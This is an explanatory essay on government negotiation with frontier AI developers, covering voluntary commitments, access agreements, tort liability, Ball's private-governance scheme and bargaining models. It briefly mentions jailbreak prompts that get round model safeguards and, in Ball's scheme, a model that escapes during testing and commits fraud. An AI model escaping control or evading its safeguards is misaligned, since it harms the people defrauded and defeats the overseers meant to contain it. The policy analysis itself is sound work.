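# Negotiating with frontier AI developers: arguments and evidence for and against

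## What governments and AI developers negotiate about

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Only a handful of these companies exist, so a government that wants them to work more safely has to decide how to deal with each one. It can ask for promises, write rules together with the companies, or write the rules itself and leave them to comply. Governments have tried all three approaches since 2023. In June 2026, the United States offered developers a voluntary scheme and, ten days later, ordered one of them to cut off its customers abroad.

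### Who sits on each side

Few companies take part, and the group changes from one document to the next. Seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023. Six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary one-page document, on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which is better known for its chips than for its models. In December, when the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord, the list had SpaceX in place of xAI (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

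"Government" covers people with different powers. Presidents and prime ministers can call company heads to negotiations and sign orders. Ministries control specific tools. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles export controls and the Pentagon buys from AI developers. Testing institutes have the technical staff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Legislators write the statutes, and the American legislators who have passed laws on frontier models are in state legislatures such as California's and New York's, not Congress.

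These officials sometimes work against each other. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws, so a developer may be negotiating with one government while that government fights another over the rules the developer must follow. A separate White House task force now handles the Accord. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it.

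### What is on the table

Governments and AI developers negotiate about a narrower set of issues than the term "AI safety" suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code, the promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. It identifies four measures that appear in all nine. A developer writes a safety framework, which sets out the severe harms its models might cause and what it will do about them. It publishes the framework, perhaps with redactions, assesses each model for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.

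Nearly all the texts also require developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Only Anthropic's proposal does not, which CSIS found surprising.

There is less agreement on other requirements. Outside audits are the clearest example, since several state bills have gained or lost a duty to hire an independent evaluator before the final vote. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. There is also disagreement about which harms count. American bills set the threshold at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. These details determine which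 models and companies a rule covers. Since the spring of 2026, governments and developers have also negotiated how early a government gets to see a new model.

### Seven forms of contact

Officials deal with developers in several ways, which differ in how much they depend on the company's consent. This section covers them in rough order, starting with those that require the least of anyone, then those that exist only because a company agreed, and finally those that apply whether or not the company agrees.

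Gathering information comes first because it doesn't change the models. It doesn't fit this sequence perfectly, since officials can ask for information or demand it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In a consultation, officials ask developers for their views before making a decision, but can ignore the answers. Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023 was a consultation of this kind.

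A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government, though no law requires the company to make or keep it. The 2023 White House promises and the Accord are both examples. Such a promise depends on the company's consent when it signs and again whenever keeping the promise becomes expensive.

An access agreement is a contract or understanding that lets a government body test a model, often before release. The first American ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed,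 so that testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The company still has to agree to the testing, but the government can then examine the model directly instead of relying on the company's promises.

A code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet duties that a law has already set. Officials draft it with industry, so developers get a say in how to comply, but the duties apply whether or not developers take part. The main example is the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies its AI Act.

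Legislators also bargain with industry over bills. The resulting law binds everyone it covers, but developers have helped to shape the text. In July 2025, California's S.B. 53 gained a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but the final version, which became law that September, did not include it. Companies' consent has no formal role in passing a bill, though their political influence can be large.

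The last item is the external rule, a legal duty that applies to a developer whether or not it agrees. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

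The labels in the list are less firm than they look. Ten days before that directive, President Trump had signed an order offering developers a voluntary framework for early government access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. By October, the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that has watched a rival lose access to its own customers may not see the framework as truly voluntary.

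### What each side has that the other wants

One thing governments want from developers is information. The US government funded and helped develop many earlier technologies, so it knew a good deal about them. It has had no such role in frontier AI, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that private companies now hold the critical information about capabilities. Officials need to know what a model can do, how its developer intends it to behave, how closely it does so, and what the company has prepared in case something goes wrong. Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold some of this information, since capabilities are commercial secrets and reports of harm are bad publicity.

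AI developers also control access to their models, and a government can learn more from testing a model for a week than from reading everything its developer publishes.

Developers also control when a model is released and who gets it first. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own, only to a small group of trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks. In June 2026 it added another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Much of what the White House sought in its June order was access to models for up to 30 days before a developer's other trusted partners get them, and a part in choosing those partners.

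Governments, for their part, can pass laws or threaten to. A legislative threat is easy to make, but it works only if developers believe that refusing to make commitments, or breaking them, will lead to a binding rule. The recent record gives them some reason to doubt this. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

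Governments can impose export controls without a new statute, as Anthropic's experience shows. Contracts give a ministry the leverage of a customer, but they can also lead to conflict. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a recent flashpoint over AI and surveillance.

Governments can offer AI developers help, which companies have asked for. CSET points out that foreign states may try to steal model weights, and that it is technically hard to defend a model while millions of untrusted users are working with it. The National Security Agency has information about such attackers that no company has. Government laboratories can also test a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons against classified data, and the National Nuclear Security Administration already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological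 risks.

The other kind of help is legal protection. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. Most of these bills concern matters such as deepfakes or biased hiring software rather than frontier models in particular, but a company that operates nationally has to keep track of them all. Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would spare it that work. The White House recommended such a law in March 2026, but it needs Congress to pass one. Congress had discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws the year before and dropped it.

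Governments can offer smaller protections too. CSET suggests that official best practices could help settle what counts as "reasonable care" when someone sues a developer. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote that White House backing might ease the worry that competition law forbids rival companies to share safety findings.

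Each party's bargaining strength depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. A developer that can legally release its model without a deal has a good outside option. So does a government that can issue an export directive at short notice, at least where it can point to national security. On less prominent but important matters, such as whether a company follows its own published safety framework, the government's outside option may be weaker, such as a bill that takes two years and then fails.

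### Talking to developers and depending on them

People who argue about negotiation often confuse whether officials should talk to developers at all with whether a safety plan should depend on the developers' agreement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government can do both, though that description makes them sound like alternatives. California's legislators took comments from AI companies and then passed a law that binds those companies.

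Whether governments should talk to AI developers depends mostly on information and influence. Officials who avoid developers may write rules for systems they do not understand, but frequent meetings risk regulatory capture, in which industry influence makes policy serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Someone worried enough about capture might want fewer meetings, or meetings with public minutes, whatever they think about voluntary commitments.

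A plan depends on agreement if it stops working when an important company refuses to agree, or agrees and later stops complying. A hold-out is a developer that stays outside an agreement and may gain from the restraint of those inside it. Amazon and Microsoft both made the 2023 promises, but neither is among the Accord's six signatories. It is far from clear that they gain anything by staying out of the Accord, but its commitments don't apply to them.

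A government can want a great deal of contact with AI developers and still want to depend on them very little. Ee and O'Brien took the 2023 commitments seriously but could not say whether they would become "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation, or how much force they would have without new legislation behind them. CSET wants officials to start with cooperation, because comprehensive legislation may be years away, and to turn to legislation if companies will not voluntarily disclose certain information. Both question what a government should have ready in case its meetings with developers produce nothing, not whether the meetings should take place.

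### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

CSIS covers most of the legislative steps listed here.

- May 2023: Vice President Harris meets the heads of leading AI companies.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden's executive order requires developers to test and report.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Twenty companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
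- June 2024: The EU enacts its AI Act.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes S.B. 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- February 2025: The summit series reaches Paris, with "Action" in its title in place of "Safety".
- Summer 2025: Congress drops the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
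- July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, and President Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a federal AI law with pre-emption.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities.
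- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump orders a voluntary framework for early government access to models.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, for about three weeks.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the Accord.
- October 2026: The White House AI task force adopts its charter.
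- 3 December 2026: The task force and the six companies agree dates for carrying out the Accord.

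## The case for talking to developers and the case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a blunt case against negotiating with AI developers in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. They want a worldwide halt to the race to build it, and they wrote the page mainly for officials who already accept the danger.

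### Four reasons to refuse

The page opens with a warning, qualified with "somewhat", about plans that involve talking to AI companies, but the argument behind the warning is stronger. It has four premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

- A plan that needs a lab head's "Yes" is probably the wrong plan. Measures strong enough to work would cost AI companies so much that their heads would object loudly.
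- No lab head can stop the race. If Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI tomorrow, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or nation would build the dangerous system.
- The executives are poor partners for a deal. Judging from public reports and private dealings, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the people running the top companies in 2025 are honest or rule-abiding enough.
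- People should have no veto over efforts to halt their own work. If Altman, the head of Google or the people behind DeepSeek can sink a plan by refusing, it is "no plan at all".

They hope they are wrong about the executives, and they encourage newcomers to read the companies' blog posts and judge for themselves, though they think the posts contain a lot of spin. If an official needs a lab leader's input, they suggest Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the only one they have seen keep his word consistently. They have low confidence in this view, and they note that some people were frightened enough of Hassabis to found rival companies. They would rather officials sought advice from independent researchers, outside scientists with a good record, and business leaders with no stake in the race. A halt would also need people who understand chip manufacturing, data centres and the monitoring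 of foreign states.

### How far those reasons reach

Whether a developer's agreement is a bad sign depends on what the government asked for. A company that agreed to a worldwide halt would be agreeing to end its main business, so if it says yes, officials have good reason to suspect that they asked for something smaller. But plenty of useful requests are smaller. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which developers would report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. No AI company objected to the basic idea, as Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details. By the essay's reckoning, the rule would have obliged about five companies to send an email every few months. Their agreement tells us that the rule was cheap for them,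 which is a different thing from its being useless to the government. (The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order, so nobody found out.)

Events in November 2023 give some support to the claim that Altman could not close his own company. OpenAI's board dismissed him, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the staff who threatened to follow, and he was back within days. The episode showed how fast money and employees can move to whoever will continue the work, although a board removing a chief executive is not the same as a chief executive closing a company.

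The point about rivals is a good argument against relying on a deal with one company, but a much weaker one against a deal with all of them, because no rival would be left to take over. Some protesters ask for roughly this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes their demand that chief executives "commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too". Someone who makes that promise gives up nothing until the others make it as well. But "everyone" has to include Chinese companies like DeepSeek and companies that nobody has founded yet, and somebody has to check on them all. Winter and Bullock observe that a consortium of AI companies might write better standards than any government could, but would still have no legal power over a member that defected. A deal with every developer therefore needs the backing of states, which makes it more like a treaty.

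Laws have the same problem, because if the United States forbade its own companies to build superintelligence, companies elsewhere could continue. This is one reason Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies alone would make catastrophe less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global halt for the same reason. The argument from replacement is therefore about how many developers a measure covers. It gives officials no reason to prefer imposing a measure on a few companies over negotiating the same measure with them.

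The value of a measure also depends on which risk it addresses. Suppose one of six developers stops its model from helping people make biological weapons. An attacker can turn to the other five, so the gain is small. If that developer instead stops its own AI agents from breaking into other people's computers, those computers are safer whatever its rivals do.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their impression of the executives' honesty without listing incidents, so a reader can't check much of it. Peter Wildeford, a writer on AI policy, describes a better documented case of a promise that did not last in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025). In 2018, after employees protested against a military project called Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in 2021,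 and removed the promise early in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, and a company can drop a promise that it made honestly.

Officials can deal with a company they distrust if they can check what it does. CAISI's access agreements already allow some checking, but the company decides which version of its model to hand over and may change it afterwards. If testers in a voluntary scheme find something alarming, the company also decides what to do about it. Distrust is a strong reason to refuse promises that nobody can check, but when officials can check a promise, the remaining worry is what happens if the company fails to keep it.

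Distrust also creates a difficulty for people who favour talks. Officials consult developers mainly to get information, and that information will be bad if executives mislead them. One remedy is to have other sources inside the company. California's S.B. 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan bill in the US Senate that would also protect people who warn the government of a serious danger when no one has broken a law.

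Hardly anyone argues openly for a company veto. Even Winter and Bullock, who are much friendlier to the industry than Yudkowsky and Soares, call it unacceptable to let the companies alone weigh AI's risks and benefits. A government seems more likely to give companies a veto unintentionally, by building a scheme that only works while they cooperate.

Chip and data-centre experts are the right people to consult about halting AI development, since an inspector can count chips without understanding the models that run on them. But a government that lets development continue under safeguards has to know what the models can do and which safeguards work, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies.

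### What developers can offer

Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, lists several tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, including watching for illicit use of a model and making it resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he also says that regulators tend to find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do. He thinks regular contact is enough to cause this, even without corruption. Such deference is one route to regulatory capture, and researchers have directly studied how often industry influence sways policy.

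Companies can also make promises faster than Congress can pass laws. The first White House commitments came about two months after Vice President Harris met the company heads in May 2023. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that Congress passed into law that year. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit of February 2025, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all just published or updated something about their safety practices. A publicized deadline can evidently get companies to put their practices in writing, but auditors still have to check whether the companies follow them.

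Another argument is that officials who don't know the technology may write bad rules. As a warning, Wildeford cites the U.S. National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews can take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. Winter and Bullock cite California's S.B. 1047, an AI bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model. The final training run for R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

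That example supports negotiation less than it first appears to. Earlier versions of S.B. 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups and others that the law would affect only very large businesses. If so, listening to industry made the definition harder to update.

Another argument is that safety law normally develops from voluntary practice. Wildeford writes that airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and that these later became the basis of federal aviation rules. He expects AI to follow a similar path. First, individual companies write policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then gather such policies into joint commitments, like those made at the White House and in Seoul. The practices that work become standard in the industry, and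 legislators can then require them and add more. The state laws that have passed did turn existing practices into legal duties, but legislators have had less success adding new requirements.

Wildeford gives the opposing case nearly as much space. Companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. They can withdraw a promise at any time, and may face no consequences if the public and the government are not watching. Aviation had decades to turn custom into law, whereas AI developers went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about four years.

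Wildeford's most serious objection is that people may not survive the first major AI failure to regulate afterwards. Pennsylvania, by contrast, was able to pass its first dam safety law after a dam in Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford still wants governments to welcome voluntary commitments and not rush into regulation, but he expects stronger measures to become necessary soon and wants officials to acquire the expertise to take them.

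### Can a promise become a legal standard?

Some supporters of voluntary commitments think tort law already gives these commitments legal force. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, partly by looking at what others in the same business do. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

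Wildeford builds on their work. Suppose most developers promise to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, experts agree that this is sensible, and testing becomes common. Another developer skips the tests, and a criminal uses its model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims' lawyers can cite the other developers' testing in their case against it. If this works, it would strongly support the case for negotiation, because the promise would count even against a developer that never made it.

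*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviews how American courts have used standards in a fairly small set of reported cases, ranging from railways and cars to medical devices and digital platforms. Courts almost never clear a defendant just for complying with a standard, and they rarely find a defendant liable just for breaking one. Judges ask what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. They also want an expert who can explain how it fits the case. AI standards have appeared before the industry has much experience of accidents, so Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat them as evidence about reasonable care rather than as the definition of it.

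A company's safety policy may be used against it if the company departs from the policy and increases the risk by doing so. But merely announcing that it follows best practices does not usually create a legal duty, because courts tend to require that someone relied on the announcement or that the announcement made the danger worse.

People who fear that companies will negotiate a low standard and then use it to escape liability can take some comfort from *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution, so it was no defence that few tugs carried radios. Hurwitz and Lu expect the same logic to apply to AI.

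Tort law has weaknesses that no standard can fix. A victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is hard if she never learns that AI was involved. Cases take years and most settle, including the prominent suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, so courts set few precedents. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so the legal standard offers the least to someone whose main fear is catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages cannot give a company enough reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and they would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

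Liability can also make developers less open. The ALI Adviser, a site run by the American Law Institute, summarises an article arguing that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to avoid investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands. The same fear might well affect promises, because a company lawyer who expects a commitment to be used in court has a strong reason to make it vague.

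### Offering developers something in return

Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern AI development, and he would use the companies' wish to escape it as leverage in negotiations. He compares AI to other basic technologies, such as the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used the phone. Intelligence has even more uses than telephones do, so he doubts that any developer could bear the cost of everything its customers do with it. He also dislikes the idea of randomly chosen judges and juries writing the first real rules for AI, because a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months or more.

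Under his scheme, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses private standards bodies. A developer may choose one, follow its standards and undergo an audit about once a year. In exchange, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models can't sue the developer in tort. The protection lapses if the developer is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escapes during testing.

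Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete, which raises the worry that developers will choose the most lenient. To prevent this, he would let the commission revoke the licence of a body that does its job badly. Every developer that body had certified would then lose protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies and those that certify careless rivals.

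This arrangement is still voluntary, but unlike a promise made at a press event, it gives the company something valuable that it can lose. The size of that benefit is uncertain. If courts turn out to be reluctant to hold developers responsible for misuse, which van der Merwe and colleagues consider possible in some states, protection from such lawsuits will be worth little and few companies will submit to audits to get it. A law that gave developers the same protection without requiring audits would leave them no reason to take part.

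Winter and Bullock like much of this, and point out that it needs a competent government office to license and oversee the private bodies. Ball's plan includes a commission to do this, but he also argues that Congress tends to underfund technical agencies, such as the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. It isn't clear why his commission would fare better, although it would have less to do.

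### Building the means to regulate first

Winter and Bullock call their own proposal radical optionality. It gives the state's abilities priority over promises and detailed rules. They ask the reader to accept four assumptions: that there is a real chance AI will change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form this change will take, that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

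If all that is right, they argue, governments should hold off on restrictive rules for now and spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparing. That means hiring technical staff, testing models, protecting whistleblowers, helping companies guard their models against theft, and requiring developers to report to the government and publish what they safely can. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the idea, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, although Britain has a smaller economy and matters less to the industry.

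Some of these measures are legal duties, so the plan does not rely on goodwill. Officials would still negotiate with developers, and the plan's main effect would be to strengthen their position. Officials with their own testers can tell when a developer is exaggerating, and those with the staff to write and enforce a good rule have a better alternative if talks collapse.

Libertarian critics fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits he can't promise that it won't, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public one day demands regulation in a hurry. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. They think the government was using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position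 in a contract negotiation.

People who want strict rules now object that preparation amounts to delay. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier AI, or a moratorium on data centres, has no realistic chance in the near future, so supporters of such measures lose nothing by backing preparation in the meantime. That is fair, but it leaves open who decides when to use the new powers, and on what evidence. A well-staffed agency with no authority to stop a release could see a disaster coming and be unable to prevent it.

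### How much depends on the danger

Ball favours negotiation even though he thinks frontier systems will soon match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares more on the consequences of failure than on AI's capabilities. He hopes for "a modicum of order" and wants competing bodies to learn by trial and error. They think the first superintelligence leaves no room for error, so a commitment that lowers the risk somewhat but lets the race go on doesn't solve the problem. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence at one in a thousand might gladly accept audits and incident reports as progress, but someone who put it at one in two might dismiss them as a formality.

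How soon the danger arrives also matters. If it is fifteen years off, there is time to try practices out, turn the good ones into law and train inspectors. If it is two years off, turning custom into statute would take too long, and so would radical optionality, which by its own account takes years. That leaves only fast instruments, ranging from promises to emergency orders. A belief in short timelines can therefore push a sensible official towards quick deals with developers or towards shutting them down, depending on how bad the official expects things to get.

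### Private work and public pressure

Safety advocates also disagree about their own methods. Many work privately, as government staff or as think-tank experts who brief officials, while others want a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report by the research group Social Change Lab that found most advocacy to be "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

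The fullest defence of private work is *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The co-founder writes that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible and consists of memos and letters to a single policymaker. In a government where three or four people decide AI policy, an advocate who opens with a prepared speech about extinction may not get a second meeting. The co-founder recommends being useful first, even on topics the advocate cares less about, and raising the larger danger once there is trust. CeSIA used this approach to get questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds into the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme that asks companies to answer a list of questions publicly.

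The essay suggests that private work also helped produce larger results, such as the Seoul commitments and the number of companies that signed the EU's code of practice, but the evidence for this is thin. The co-founder does not know who was responsible for many of these results, says that CeSIA was absent from most of the discussions, and partly accepts a colleague's objection that outside pressure may have been what gained access for private talks. One reader added that private work can't be corrected because nobody sees it fail.

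In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour argues that the insiders have misread the problem. Alfour designed the campaign of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators directly about the risk of extinction. He says that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of this risk, but policy organisations behave as though these people had heard the argument and needed careful persuading, so they worry about seeming respectable. He has also put a sharper criticism to CeSIA, which measures its success partly by how often official documents adopt its recommendations. He argues that if officials adopt the wording that easily, they already found it acceptable.

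CeSIA's co-founder takes that criticism seriously but answers that modest requests, such as mandatory incident reporting, can pass, and that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium may neglect them. Public campaigning has still grown. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

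Negotiators may need the campaigners. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise suffers only if people notice and officials respond, and officials respond more readily when voters care. When a government isn't interested, private advocates have a harder time than campaigners do. CeSIA's co-founder concedes that much of the organisation's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to engage through 2028. The essay's only remedy is for people with access to the White House to use that access.

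## What bargaining theory predicts

Public campaigns, draft bills and export directives all affect a negotiation by changing what each side can expect if the talks fail. Economists have studied such negotiations since the 1990s, mostly over pollution, where a government wants a factory to clean up, no law yet requires it, and the factory offers to do some of the work voluntarily. A government that wants safer AI faces much the same problem, so economic models of pollution control are a natural place to start. Researchers have since modelled AI development as well.

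### Outside options

A sensible party rejects any deal worse than its outside option, meaning what it expects if the talks fail. Suppose a developer can supply safety at a cost of 1 per unit, and expects to lose 30 if the talks fail because a law may follow. It will agree to supply up to 30 units. The government expects the equivalent of only 20 units if the talks fail, because getting the law passed would take effort. Any deal between 20 and 30 units is therefore acceptable to both, and they bargain over where in that range to settle.

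Economists often predict the result with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, use a version in which the two sides settle on the amount q that makes this product as large as possible:

[U(q) − U₀]^α × [C₀ − C(q)]^(1−α)

U(q) is what the government gets from the deal, and U₀ is what it expects to get without a deal. C(q) is what the deal costs the company, and C₀ is the cost the company expects without a deal. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the government's bargaining power.

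If the two sides have equal power, the government in the example gets 25 units. A much tougher government, with α at 0.8, gets 28, but so does one with equal power if it raises its outside option from 20 to 26. Officials who can't out-argue a company's lawyers can therefore improve their terms by preparing a better fallback, as Winter and Bullock propose.

### The regulator, the firm and the legislature

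Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built a model that later researchers keep returning to. In their model the firm negotiates because the legislature might otherwise pass a law. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides based on Charles Kolstad's textbook, goes through a game of this kind move by move:

1. The regulator offers the firm an agreement to clean up a certain amount, or makes no offer.
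2. The firm accepts or refuses.
3. If they have no agreement, the legislature passes a law with probability p. Otherwise it does nothing and the firm carries on as before.

If the firm accepts, the game ends there and no law follows. So the firm has to compare the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. Let a_V be the amount of clean-up in the agreement and c_V its cost per unit, and let a_M and c_M be the same things under a mandatory law. The firm accepts if

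c_V × a_V ≤ p × c_M × a_M

The regulator makes a similar comparison, using the benefit to society minus the cost of the clean-up. It won't offer an agreement worth less than p times the value of the law.

The slides assume that clean-up costs less per unit under an agreement because the firm can choose its own method. The two sides can share this saving. Segerson and Miceli show in a working paper from the year before, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), that with a single firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

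The agreement may be very small if the law is unlikely to pass. Suppose the law would require a firm to supply 100 units at a cost of 1 each, and the firm could supply them voluntarily for two-thirds of that cost. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will accept up to 45 units. If it has a 3% chance, the firm will accept up to 4.5. Segerson and Miceli find that the agreement is generally stronger when the law is more likely to pass, and that if the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though it may not. In this model, a government gives up its main source of leverage if it rules out legislation in order to keep the talks friendly.

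### A worked example

In the model, an agreement completely removes the threat of a law. A real pledge would probably only reduce that threat, because legislators can still act later.

A law with a 30% chance of passing would cost a firm 100 and yield 100 units of safety. The firm's expected cost is therefore 30, and the public's expected gain is 30 units of safety. The firm then makes a pledge, some legislators lose interest, and the chance of a law falls to 10%. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the pledge.

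Suppose the pledge costs the firm 20 and gives the public 20 units. The firm now has a 90% chance of paying 20 and a 10% chance of paying 100, so it expects to pay 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28. The public expects to receive 28 units by the same calculation. Both figures are 2 lower than without the pledge, so the firm has gained at the public's expense, even though it kept its word and did something that no law required.

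| Situation | Firm's expected cost | Public's expected units of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 30 | 30 |
| Pledge of 20 units, costing 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Pledge of 30 units, costing 20 | 28 | 37 |
| Unenforced pledge: 5 units delivered, costing 5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

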